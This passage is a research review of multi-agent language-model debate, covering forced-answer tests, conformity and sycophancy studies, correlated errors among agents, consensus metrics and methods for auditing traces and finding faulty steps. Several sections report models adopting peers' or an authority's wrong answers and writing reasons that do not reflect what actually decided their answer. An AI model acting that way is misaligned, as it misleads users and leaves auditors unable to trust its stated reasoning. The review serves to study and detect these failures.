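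They repeated this with three open-weight models on questions about knowledge, values and safety. They left out questions with numerical answers because the method needs a list of options.

| Model | Changes already fixed in debate | Changes already fixed in reflection | Questions on which debate had the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 64% |
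| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 86% |

The last column covers only questions on which agents changed their answers in both conditions, which rules out the explanation that debate prompted changes on different questions. The effect is large for Qwen and Gemma and noticeably weaker for Llama.

A matching forced answer doesn't prove that the later reasoning had no effect. Agents may often lean towards their peers at first and then reason their way back, and the test would miss these cases because it includes only agents that ended up switching. Batra and colleagues have some evidence against this. They also sampled agents that kept their answers, and 97–99% of these gave the same answer when interrupted before writing. If written reasoning often stopped agents from switching, many of them should have given a peer's answer at that point.

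Batra and colleagues ran two controls on Qwen to test whether the result depended on the text just before the forced answer. They first inserted a neutral sentence, repeated until it was as long as the missing reasoning. This made little difference, with 62.9% of changes fixed in debate and 15.6% in reflection. They then inserted reasoning that the model had written for a different question, and the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43.0 points to 4.6.

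They take this to mean that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect, but most of the shrinkage came from a rise in the reflection figure, from 22.3% to 48.0%. The debate figure fell less, from 65.4% to 52.6%, so more than half of the changes in debate were still recoverable despite the irrelevant reasoning. It is unclear why the reflection figure rose. An agent stopped immediately after reading its own previous answer may tend to repeat it, and any intervening argument may weaken that tendency.

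The written reasoning may still have affected many of the answers. Between about a third and a half of the changes in debate were not fixed in advance, and all three models are small, at 8 to 10 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The test also excludes cases like the download problem, in which ChatGPT reached a total that it could not have copied. An auditor has more reason to think a calculation produced the answer when that answer is new to the debate than when the agent has just read it.

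### What agents respond to in a message

To find out which part of a message changed an agent's mind, Batra and colleagues prepared several versions of it. One contained the peers' full responses, one only their final answers, and one their reasoning without the final-answer line. A last version removed the peers altogether. For an agent that had answered X and read a peer who answered Y, they measured the margin

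m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

where p is the probability the model gives to each option. Compared with the version without peers, the answers alone raised Qwen's margin by 0.59 and the reasoning alone raised it by 1.31. In terms of odds, the answers made Y about 1.8 times as likely relative to X, and the reasoning made it about 3.7 times as likely. The reasoning's share of the influence was

1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31) = 69%

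On Gemma the share was 60%. On values questions, the one category with figures for all three models, it ranged from 66% to 70%.

These shares probably overstate the importance of the argument itself, because a paragraph that argues for Y will often name Y even after the final-answer line is removed. The separate effects of the reasoning and the final-answer line also don't always add up to the effect of the full message. Their sum was smaller than the full effect on Llama and larger on Gemma.

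In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents difficult multiple-choice questions and selected those on which the agents disagreed, which left 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions. In 1,923 pairs, the agent changed its answer when it only had to reconsider. In another 960, it kept its answer when reconsidering but adopted a peer's answer after seeing what the peers had chosen. In another 487, it kept its answer under both of those conditions and adopted a peer's answer only when it could also read the peers' reasoning.

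The agents in that last group seem to be ones that only an argument could persuade, though some of this must be chance. When Hao and colleagues asked the model identical questions several times on a smaller benchmark, 22.4% of pairs of responses differed. An agent that happened to keep its answer in two runs might have changed it in a third regardless of what it read.

In a more direct experiment, they showed an agent one peer's fixed wrong answer and varied the text that came with it. They had selected cases where GPT-4o seemed susceptible. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64.4% of the time and the same answer with a plausible but false argument 87.0% of the time. Adding the argument raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Generic text that didn't address the question raised GPT-4o's rate to 78.2%, so GPT-4o may have responded partly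 to the appearance of reasoning. The same text made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the answer than a simple assertion did.

The apparent author of a message also affects an agent's answer. Batra and colleagues swapped the text labelled as an agent's own previous opinion with a peer's response, without changing the wording of either. Labelling a response as the agent's own raised the margin in its favour by 0.749 on Qwen, 1.086 on Llama and 1.302 on Gemma, roughly doubling the odds on Qwen and nearly quadrupling them on Gemma. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt changed the odds by only about 3%. On Qwen, changing a peer's stated track record from poor to strong moved the margin by 0.560, while describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public moved it by 0.077. Because the same words can have a different effect when they are labelled differently,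 an auditor needs the exact prompt each agent received, including the labels.

A researcher can change an agent's answer by deleting, replacing or relabeling an incoming message, so the message is a real cause of the answer. The reasons the agent then writes often come after a choice that the researcher could already have detected, though some written reasoning clearly does change answers. In a debate, one agent's reasons become part of what another agent reads in the next round, so a justification that had no effect on its writer's answer may still persuade its reader.

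### Does the bias arrive before or during the reasoning?

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, seem to disagree with Batra and colleagues. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user or an authority, by adding a remark to a question. The remark said that either the user or a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Six models answered with and without step-by-step reasoning.

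Reasoning usually helped. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B had originally answered correctly, the professor's supposed opinion led it to the wrong answer 50.7% of the time when it answered directly and 18.4% when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reasoning raised the rate from 16.0% to 25.1%.

Feng and colleagues then examined three open models with a tool that converts intermediate activations into word probabilities. At ten points in each chain of thought, they compared the model's preference for the suggested answer with its preference for the answer it gave without a suggestion. When a model gave the suggested answer both with and without reasoning, its preference for that answer grew over the chain of thought. When reasoning corrected the bias, the preference shifted back toward the answer the model gave without a suggestion. They conclude that the sycophantic decision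 develops during the reasoning and is not fixed by the input.

In the researchers' own measurements, the models already leaned towards the suggestion before they produced any output. The later change in preference is also partly a result of how the researchers sorted the cases. If they pick out responses in which the direct answer was biased and the reasoned answer was not, we should expect the preference to change in between. A smooth average can also come from many chains of reasoning that each switched suddenly at a different point. The measurements still support the finding that an early leaning can strengthen or reverse, which is compatible with Batra and colleagues' result that about half of Llama's changes were not fixed in advance.

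The written reasons showed little of this. In most of the corrected cases, the text contained no mention of the suggestion and no closer examination of the suggested answer than usual. When a model gave in on a factual question, it most often wrote reasoning that supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly switched to the suggested one. A reader can catch this inconsistency without access to the model. On questions of opinion, the models more often wrote a one-sided argument, which is much harder to tell from a sincere one.

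Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, show that a model can abandon a correct answer without writing any reasoning. They chose 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with high confidence, then showed it arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Each prompt ended partway through a sentence giving the answer, so Llama had to produce the answer's letter next. Some prompts also had a closing line, "All three perspectives agree the answer is X". The table shows how often Llama abandoned the correct answer.

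| Arguments for the wrong answer | Without the closing line | With the closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately weak | 10.25% | 45.50% |
| Persuasive | 35.75% | 81.00% |

The line adds no information that the model couldn't work out from the three arguments above it, yet it more than doubled the rate. Better arguments also made a large difference, so this doesn't show that content is irrelevant. In another experiment, a single agent that only asserted the right answer had 80–90% of the protective effect of one that argued for it. This suggests that bare answers matter more than Batra and colleagues found, though their agents were reading one another's drafts, not responses from a panel that had mostly agreed on an error.

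All three studies used Llama-3.1-8B, which makes it easier to see whether they conflict. Kumarappan and Mujoo show that reading alone can change a forced answer, but not whether Llama would have recovered if it had been free to reason. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it often would. This fits poorly with Batra and colleagues' finding that Llama agents that kept their answers had almost always held on to them from the start, which leaves few that could have recovered their answers by reasoning.

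The most likely explanation is that a debating agent's prompt includes its own first response, with its reasoning, while the models in the other two studies had no earlier response of their own. The large effect of labelling text as the agent's own fits this explanation. If it is right, some of the protection that reasoning offers comes from what an agent wrote before it saw its peers' responses, and its first response may be better evidence of why it holds a view than its later defence of that view. Researchers could test this by deleting the first response from the prompt and repeating the forced-answer test.

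### Saying "I agree" and changing an answer

A reader may also take an agent's stated agreement with the others as a sign of its own position. Qian tested this on 50 survey questions about politics and society, which have no correct answers. Two or three agents gave their views and then replied to each other. Before each reply, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test the other position, or no instruction about tone. It then reported how much it agreed with the message it was replying to and gave its current answer to the question.

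Depending on the mix of models, agents reported strong agreement with the other message in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. Another model, which saw neither the instructions nor the agents' own ratings, mostly rated the agreement in the replies' text similarly. Yet 92.2–96.6% of final answers to the survey questions matched the initial ones.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the agents were rating a message, not the survey answer. In one exchange, both agents completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. One challenged the other's claim that university is a fundamental right. The other conceded the point and rewrote its reasons but kept its answer, which is roughly what one would expect if the answer did not depend on the written reasons.

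Qian also secretly told some agents to oppose whatever they had just read. The share of replies to them that reported leaning towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share of recipients who changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The instructions did not appear in the messages, so someone reading only the exchange would have seen frequent disagreement but could not have known that Qian had ordered it.

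Explicit concessions were more informative. Agents that strongly agreed with pushback they had received switched their answers every time in two of the three groups of models and 55% of the time in the third. Each group had only 16 to 20 of these turns, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they suggest that auditors should pay more attention to concessions after a challenge than to general expressions of agreement. Opinion questions may also make agents unusually stubborn, since no calculation can prove an agent wrong.

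### Splitting a question across contexts

If an agent settles on an answer because it can see the whole question and everyone else's conclusions, one remedy is to show it less. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) by having a model break a question into smaller ones, answer each in a separate context, and combine the answers. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, the reasoning was more faithful on tests like those described above, but the answers were somewhat less accurate. Jia and Mu cite the work as evidence that faithfulness depends on how one elicits the reasoning.

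The jewel problem shows why giving each step to a separate agent should help. Suppose one agent is told only to halve 973,054, a second receives the result and adds 5, and a third subtracts 2. The third agent doesn't know that the question is about jewels or what answer anyone expects, so its output has to depend on the number it received. An auditor can confirm this by changing that number. The written figures now connect each stage to the next, although they don't show how the first agent did the division.

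Ordinary debate, by contrast, shows every agent the full question and its peers' answers before asking for reasons. This can help agents catch mistakes. When DiMo's Generator wrote 485,527, the Evaluator could flag the mistake because it could see the original number. Agents that had to add 5 and subtract 2 without seeing that number would have no reason to object.

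## What agreement and disagreement between agents show

If two agents give different answers to a question with only one correct answer, an auditor can be sure that at least one of them is wrong without following either argument. Agreement doesn't prove that the shared answer is correct. It is weaker evidence when the agents could easily have made the same mistake, and in a debate they have usually read each other's work, so one may have adopted the other's error.

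### Why a majority needs independent errors

The usual argument for trusting a majority is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785). *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: voters choose between two options, they are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and none influences another. Under those conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent.

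Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. To find out where, researchers score each agent as right or wrong on many questions and calculate the correlation ρ between the agents' scores. It is 0 if the agents fail independently and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. For N agents with accuracy p, the share of agents that are right has a variance of

p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With n independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters to which the group is equivalent:

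n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this correction to studies of voting by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. For three agents, the effective number of voters is n = 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents. A correlation of 0.25 gives 2 effective voters. A correlation of 0.94 gives about 1.04, so the second and third agents add almost nothing. Larger groups don't help much either, because n can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.25, a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

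Using different models helps only partly, because they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, with no communication between them. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent voters. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those unanimous answers were right. Kohli calculates that independent voters with the same accuracy would have reached 99.99%. An answer counted as right if it matched the most common label among 100 people. The sample included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. But the same pattern appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

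Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling* notes that wrong answers to open-ended problems tend to scatter, so the right answer can win a vote even when fewer than half of the agents reach it. Two agents that separately halve 973,054 and both write 486,527 provide better evidence than two that both choose option B, because they could have written so many other numbers. The formula for effective voters doesn't account for this because it uses only whether each agent was right.

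### Agreement after a debate

Batra and colleagues applied the three-agent formula to their debates and to the control, in which agents only reflected. On questions where the agents' first answers differed, debating agents were equivalent to 1.15–1.33 effective voters after three rounds and 1.02–1.07 after twelve. Agents that only reflected were still equivalent to 1.70–2.10 after twelve.

Selecting these questions makes the agents look more independent than they are, because it leaves out questions that were easy for all three or that all three got wrong. Across all questions with a reference answer, the figures after three rounds were 1.07 for debate and 1.27–1.62 for reflection. Copies of one model were therefore far from independent even when they never communicated.

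A low number of effective voters doesn't mean that debate made the answers worse. If every debate ended in unanimity, the correlation would be 1 whether the agents were right in 90% of debates or in 10%. Compared with a vote on the first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points on both Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%) and Gemma. The 0.5-point rise on Llama could be chance.

The clearer change was in how often all the agents agreed on a wrong answer. After three rounds, Qwen agents did so on 9.8% of questions in debate and 6.6% in reflection. For Llama, the figures were 19.2% and 11.8%. Across the three models, the rate was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher in debate than in reflection.

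Disagreement is a weaker warning sign after debate. In the twelve-round runs, Qwen agents were unanimous on 99.3% of 600 questions after debate and 83.6% after reflection. An auditor who sent every split decision to an expert would send fewer than 1% of the debates and about 16% of the reflection runs. But on the questions with a reference answer, 13.7% of the debates ended in a unanimous error, and the auditor would send none of these to the expert.

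When a debate began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, the agents settled on the first majority's answer 73–83% of the time. On Qwen the share was 76% whether the final answer was right or wrong, so knowing that the majority prevailed doesn't help an auditor judge whether it was right. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama debates ended in unanimous support for that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, in reflection. An auditor who wants to count votes should count the first answers, which the agents gave before reading anything from each other.

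### The martingale argument

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, in a simple model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next (in mathematical terms, the belief is a martingale). This gives a theoretical reason to expect little from the discussion itself.

In the model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. It then reads a set of answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. Suppose three agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a belief of 3/5 = 0.6 in the right answer. Each reads three answers, of which an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 are right. The expected belief after the round is

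(3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 0.6

If all three agents pick the right answer, their belief in it rises to 6/8, and if none do, it falls to 3/8. Such changes cancel out on average across debates. The proof works for any starting weights, as long as each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this condition, but agents that read only some of the others may not.

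Debate leaves each agent's expected belief unchanged but makes the group's vote slightly less accurate. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After a round of debate, the vote is right 64.2% of the time, because all three agents have updated on the same three answers and a lucky or unlucky draw affects them all.

Choi and colleagues also compared debate with voting in experiments with five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9% accuracy, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Some results look worse than the theory allows. On simple arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time, but the group's vote after three rounds of one form of debate was right only 67.0% of the time. The theorem concerns individual agents and not the vote, but such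 a large drop is hard to explain if each agent was still as accurate as before.

The assumption most open to challenge is that agents only count answers. The model doesn't represent arguments, so an agent that notices the missing turn in the rolling-circle puzzle has no more influence than one that repeats the wrong answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a rival theory, in which one strongly correct response raises the group's expected accuracy in the next round.

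In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let arguments add extra weight to an answer beyond the count. They show that an agent's belief in the right answer then rises if and only if that answer's share of the extra weight is larger than the agent's current belief in it. In the example above, the right answer would need more than 60% of the extra weight. Plausible but false arguments, like the ones that swayed GPT-4o in Hao and colleagues' experiment, would reduce its share.

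Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model. Zhao and colleagues found no gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent one with Qwen3-4B. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident messages and confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar result for agents whose training has made them better critics of what they read. Choi and colleagues tried a version in which an agent that reached the right answer could no longer change it. After five rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B was 82.9%, well above voting, but this method requires knowing the right answer in advance.

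The theorem is best read as describing debate among agents that can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Such agents would converge anyway, so an auditor who sees convergence should check the transcript for something that could have favoured the truth, such as a corrected calculation.

### The same answer for different reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer while contradicting each other about why it is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with a constructed example in which three agents recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. One says atropine stimulates β1-adrenergic receptors, another that it blocks M2 muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Atropine is the right drug, and the second explanation is correct. The third is especially bad because inhibiting that enzyme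 would tend to slow the heart further. A vote count would show three agents in favour, even though at most one has a sound reason.

To measure how common this is, Wang and Yang developed Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment (CARA), which compares the reasoning of only the agents that voted for the winning answer. A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and compares every step with every step from another agent. If a classifier puts the probability of a contradiction above 0.7, the pair scores −1. Otherwise, its score is the cosine similarity of the two steps' embeddings, which is close to 1 when the embeddings represent similar meanings.

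For each step, the program keeps only the highest score against the other agent's steps. It averages these scores for each agent, then averages the two agents' results. If one agent's steps have best matches of 0.9 and 0.6, and the other's have 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the averages are 0.75 and 0.60, and the pair scores 0.675. The program then adds 1 and halves the result to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives about 0.84. The score for a question is the average over all pairs of agreeing agents.

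Wang and Yang also report the average similarity and the share of best matches that are contradictions. If the software follows the published formula, the second measure can miss contradictions. A step's best match is −1 only when the step contradicts everything in the other agent's reasoning, so one harmless remark about slow heartbeats would keep the clash over receptors from being counted.

Wang and Yang ran three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on MedThink-Bench, a set of medical questions with reasoning written by experts. After one round of debate, the contradiction rate fell from 0.144 to 0.054, but similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. They call this combination the consistency illusion, and suggest that agents delete the claims that cause conflict without adopting shared reasons. On MedQA, a set of four-option exam questions, both measures also fell, but the overall CARA score hardly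 changed.

The fall in contradictions is uncertain because some questions are missing from the measurement. CARA requires at least two agents with the same answer, and the share of MedThink-Bench questions without such a pair rose from 5.6% before debate to 14.2% after it. If every missing question counted as wholly contradictory, the rate after debate would be 0.188, above the 0.161 that Wang and Yang found for agents that voted independently. This assumption is extreme, since the missing questions would need an average rate of about 0.81 just to raise the rate after debate to 0.161.

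Wang and Yang say that the drop in the overall CARA score also holds up in the same test. That result was almost certain, because they gave the missing questions a very low score, which makes debate look worse. Giving those questions a perfect score instead would raise debate's score from 0.881 to about 0.898, slightly above the 0.895 for independent voting. Their conclusion is still more likely to be right, though, because agents that couldn't agree on an answer probably didn't reason alike.

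The many three-way splits after debate are odd, given that Batra and colleagues' agents moved towards unanimity. One possible reason is that the software couldn't find an answer in some replies. The second-round prompt contains a request for an answer but doesn't repeat the instruction to think step by step. In a smaller sample, 5.0% of the responses that counted towards agreement contained no reasoning that the software could extract. Shorter replies would also give the software fewer steps to match, which might account for part of the fall in similarity.

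People's judgements provide only weak support for the measure. Three medically trained annotators rated how well the reasoning matched in 50 pairs of responses. They agreed closely with one another, but their ratings correlated with CARA at 0.26, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 50 pairs. Wang and Yang point out that the pairs all had fairly high CARA scores, which limits the correlation one could expect. The ratings are more reassuring about debate than the atropine example is, because even the third of pairs with the lowest CARA scores averaged 4.00 out of 5, defined in the instructions as "substantially aligned".

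### Claims, grounds and stances

Wang and Yang's remedy, the Grounded Debate Protocol, changes only the prompts. Agents write each step as a claim, followed by a ground that names the medical fact, mechanism or guideline behind it. In the second round they must also agree with, disagree with or extend the other agents' claims. An agent that disagrees must give its own ground. The prompt also tells agents not to change an answer merely because others disagree.

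In one example, a patient has a fasting blood glucose of 140 mg/dL on two occasions. Agents in an ordinary debate write that they agree and that the "clinical picture" supports metformin. Under the protocol, one agent claims that the patient meets the criteria for type 2 diabetes and cites as its ground the American Diabetes Association's threshold of 126 mg/dL on two occasions. An auditor can look up that threshold but can't check an unspecified "clinical picture".

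The table shows the results on MedThink-Bench. "Expert points" is the share of steps in the experts' reasoning that match at least one of the agents' steps.

| Condition | Contradiction rate | Similarity | Expert points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voting | 0.161 | 0.801 | 88.8% |
| Ordinary debate, first answers | 0.144 | 0.801 | 87.4% |
| Ordinary debate, revised answers | 0.054 | 0.769 | 80.2% |
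| Grounded debate, first answers | 0.137 | 0.836 | 88.2% |
| Grounded debate, revised answers | 0.127 | 0.914 | 85.6% |

Similarity rose sharply, and the protocol raised the overall CARA score by 1.43 to 1.99 standard deviations compared with ordinary debate across two datasets and two base models. Accuracy did not improve, and it fell compared with independent voting by 2.4 points on both datasets with Qwen and by 6.0 points with Llama, though none of these drops was statistically significant.

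One objection is that agents sound more alike because the protocol makes them restate each other's claims. Suppose one agent claims that atropine blocks M2 receptors. A second agent, whose explanation is β1 stimulation, must respond to that claim and will probably repeat it. The repeated sentence closely matches the original even if the second agent's own explanation hasn't changed.

Wang and Yang tested part of this objection by deleting the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the transcripts and recalculating the scores. The effect shrank by only 6–10%, but the deletion left the restated sentences in place. They also point out that most of the gain comes from the round with stances, not from the format of the first answers. Restating would produce the same pattern, and they themselves write that a response with a stance "necessarily shares reasoning vocabulary" with the other agents.

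Comparison with the experts' reasoning is a better test because the experts didn't use the format. Grounded debate scored 0.813 for alignment with the experts, ordinary debate 0.802 and independent voting 0.809. Grounded debate avoids much of the harm that ordinary debate does, but it scores barely higher than independent voting and covers fewer of the experts' points. GPT-4o also rated the alignment of the reasoning higher in grounded debates (4.86 out of 5) than in ordinary ones (4.50), though restated claims could have influenced that rating too.

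Much of the rise in similarity may therefore come from agents restating each other's claims. A control in which agents had to repeat those claims without judging them would help show whether it does. The format may still be useful to auditors, because its contradiction rate is more than twice that of ordinary debate after revision, and they can investigate contradictions that remain in the text.

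### Finding a correct minority

Disagreement is most useful when an agent has the right answer but would be outvoted. Zhao and colleagues call these cases recoverable headroom. Suppose a vote is right on 70 questions out of 100, and at least one agent is right on 20 of the other 30. If a better method recovers 8 of those 20, solves 1 of the 10 that no agent got right, and gets 5 wrong that the vote had right, the net gain is 4 questions. The headroom can be large. *The Cost of Consensus* tested teams of ten agents and found that the right answer was present but outvoted on up to 32.3% of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models without debate and found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%.

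*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which is meant to recover these answers by examining where agents' reasoning diverges. It takes the traces from an existing multi-agent system and replaces the final vote.

1. A program splits each agent's trace into short steps, each meant to contain one calculation, fact or inference.
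2. It builds a tree by adding the traces one at a time. If a new step's embedding is similar enough to a step already at that point in the tree, the program merges the two and records that another agent took the same path. Otherwise, it starts a new branch.
3. It marks every point with two or more branches as a divergence point. For each one it prepares a packet that contains the shared steps leading up to the split and the next few steps of each branch.
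4. A language model acting as auditor picks the branch with the best reasoning. It checks facts and arithmetic, logic, the constraints in the question, any assumptions, and whether the reasoning is concise.
5. The program follows the chosen branch to the next divergence point and repeats the process until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open, so that one bad choice early on doesn't rule out the right answer.

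In one of their examples, the majority gets a pizza problem wrong. The auditor rejects one branch because it mixes up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another because it counts someone called Kate among the people eating. Both mistakes are easier to spot when the competing steps are side by side than in a long solution.

Merging steps by similarity can hide arithmetic disagreements. In the jewel problem, the lines "half of 973,054 is 485,527" and "half of 973,054 is 486,527" differ by one digit. Their embeddings would probably be very close, and if the program merged them, the auditor would not see the disagreement at the step where it began.

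The auditor's packet includes the number of agents that support each branch. Yang and colleagues prompt the auditor to judge branches by their reasoning rather than their popularity, but a language model may still favour the larger group. They therefore train it on disagreements from questions with known answers. Each training example pairs a branch that led to the right answer with one that led to a wrong answer, and training makes the auditor more likely to choose the first. They balance the examples so that the auditor can't succeed by following the majority. However, nobody checks the reasoning in the preferred branch, so training would also favour a branch that reached the right answer by luck through a bad argument.

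AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. The next table separates questions that the majority of agents answered correctly from those that only a minority answered correctly. AMC is a set of problems from American maths competitions.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
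|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model judging whole traces | 89.60% | 6.70% | 83.33% | 72.73% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.28% | 65.35% | 91.67% | 81.82% |

Recovering 65.35% of the minority answers on GSM8K is impressive, particularly since a judge that read the whole traces recovered only 6.70%. The AMC result needs more caution because it may come from only about two dozen problems. AgentAuditor's two AMC percentages match 11 right out of 12 and 9 right out of 11.

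AgentAuditor also overturned some correct majorities, 2.72% of them on GSM8K and 8.33% on AMC. At the AMC rates, it beats majority voting only if cases with a correct minority are at least a tenth as common as cases with a correct majority. They probably are when weak models work on hard problems, but auditing might make a stronger group less accurate.

Yang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and AgentAuditor's advantage over voting shrank even within that range. On GSM8K, it gained 3.3–4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4–0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B, for which voting was already right more than 92% of the time. These results provide little evidence about how much AgentAuditor would help current frontier models.

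AgentAuditor can't help when all the agents share an error. If they reason alike, the tree has no divergence point, and the program returns the answer they agree on. If they take different routes to wrong answers, the auditor can only choose among those routes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both limits and warn that a structured audit may look more trustworthy than a simple vote. Using more varied models would make shared errors rarer, but all nine of Kohli's models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. To catch such an error, an auditor has to check steps that no agent has disputed.

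## Finding the faulty step by reading the trace

Once an auditor knows that a run ended in a wrong answer, they have to find the step that caused it. Sometimes reading the trace is enough, as with the figure of 485,527 in the jewel problem. Researchers have tested how well language models can find the faulty step, mostly on traces from teams of agents that search the web, run code and hand tasks to one another. The best models find it in about half of short traces and in fewer long ones. Part of the problem is that even experts who read the same trace often blame different steps.

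### What counts as the faulty step

Failure attribution takes a failed run and returns a pair (i, t), an agent and a step. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, give the usual formal definition of a decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the run continue. Call the new run τ(i, t). The pair (i, t) is a candidate if

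Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

The decisive error is the candidate with the smallest t.

An invented debate shows how this differs from finding a mistake. A school is taking 130 pupils and 14 teachers on a trip, and each coach has 48 seats. The 144 people fill three coaches exactly, so the right answer is three. One agent solves the problem, and a second has instructions to check the solution.

| Step | Agent | Claim | Is it correct? |
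|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solver | Two coaches seat 98 people, which is too few | No, they seat 96 |
| 2 | Solver | There are 154 people | No, there are 144 |
| 3 | Solver | Three coaches seat 144, so the school needs four | It follows from step 2, but the conclusion is false |
| 4 | Checker | The sums are right and the answer is four | No |

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are wrong. Step 3 is harder to classify because it is valid reasoning from a false premise. For this reason, *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of step-by-step maths solutions, marks only the earliest error in each solution.

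The first wrong step is step 1, but correcting it wouldn't help, since 96 seats are also too few. The decisive error is step 2, because the solver would have reached the right answer if it had written 144 there.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) would blame the checker instead. Under their rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a mistake isn't decisive as long as a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch it and still can. The run was recoverable until the checker approved the sums, so the fault lies at step 4. If the second agent had been an ordinary debater with no instructions to check anything, the fault would lie at step 2. Deciding which agent is at fault therefore requires knowing the second agent's prompt, which isn't in the four messages.

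Chen and colleagues' rule suits an engineer deciding which part of the system to repair, but an auditor who wants to know why the answer is wrong will learn more from the 154.

Both definitions also require readers to imagine how a run could have gone differently. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, someone could "correct" step 1 by writing the whole solution there, which would make the first step decisive in almost any run. The correction has to be limited to the mistake in that step, and readers may disagree about what that includes. Chen and colleagues formally define the decisive step as the point after which every feasible continuation fails. But language models sample their output, so some continuation could nearly always recover. If the definition is taken literally, failure would rarely become inevitable before the last step, so in practice annotators have to judge which recoveries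 were reasonable to expect.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues introduced this task in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Experts labelled each run with the agent and the step at fault. The shorter traces come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and the longer ones from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team led by an orchestrator agent that plans the work and assigns it to the others.

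The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a model to find the faulty step:

- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the steps in order, decides whether each one is the mistake, and stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

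The second and third methods replace one hard question with several easier ones, but one wrong answer can make the search fail. A model that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has only a 38% chance of reaching the 20th step without a false alarm. Binary search takes about five choices in a trace of 29 steps, so a model that gets each choice right 70% of the time would find the faulty step only 17% of the time.

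The early results were poor. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o named the right agent in 51.1–54.3% of the runs and the right step in 12.5–13.5%.

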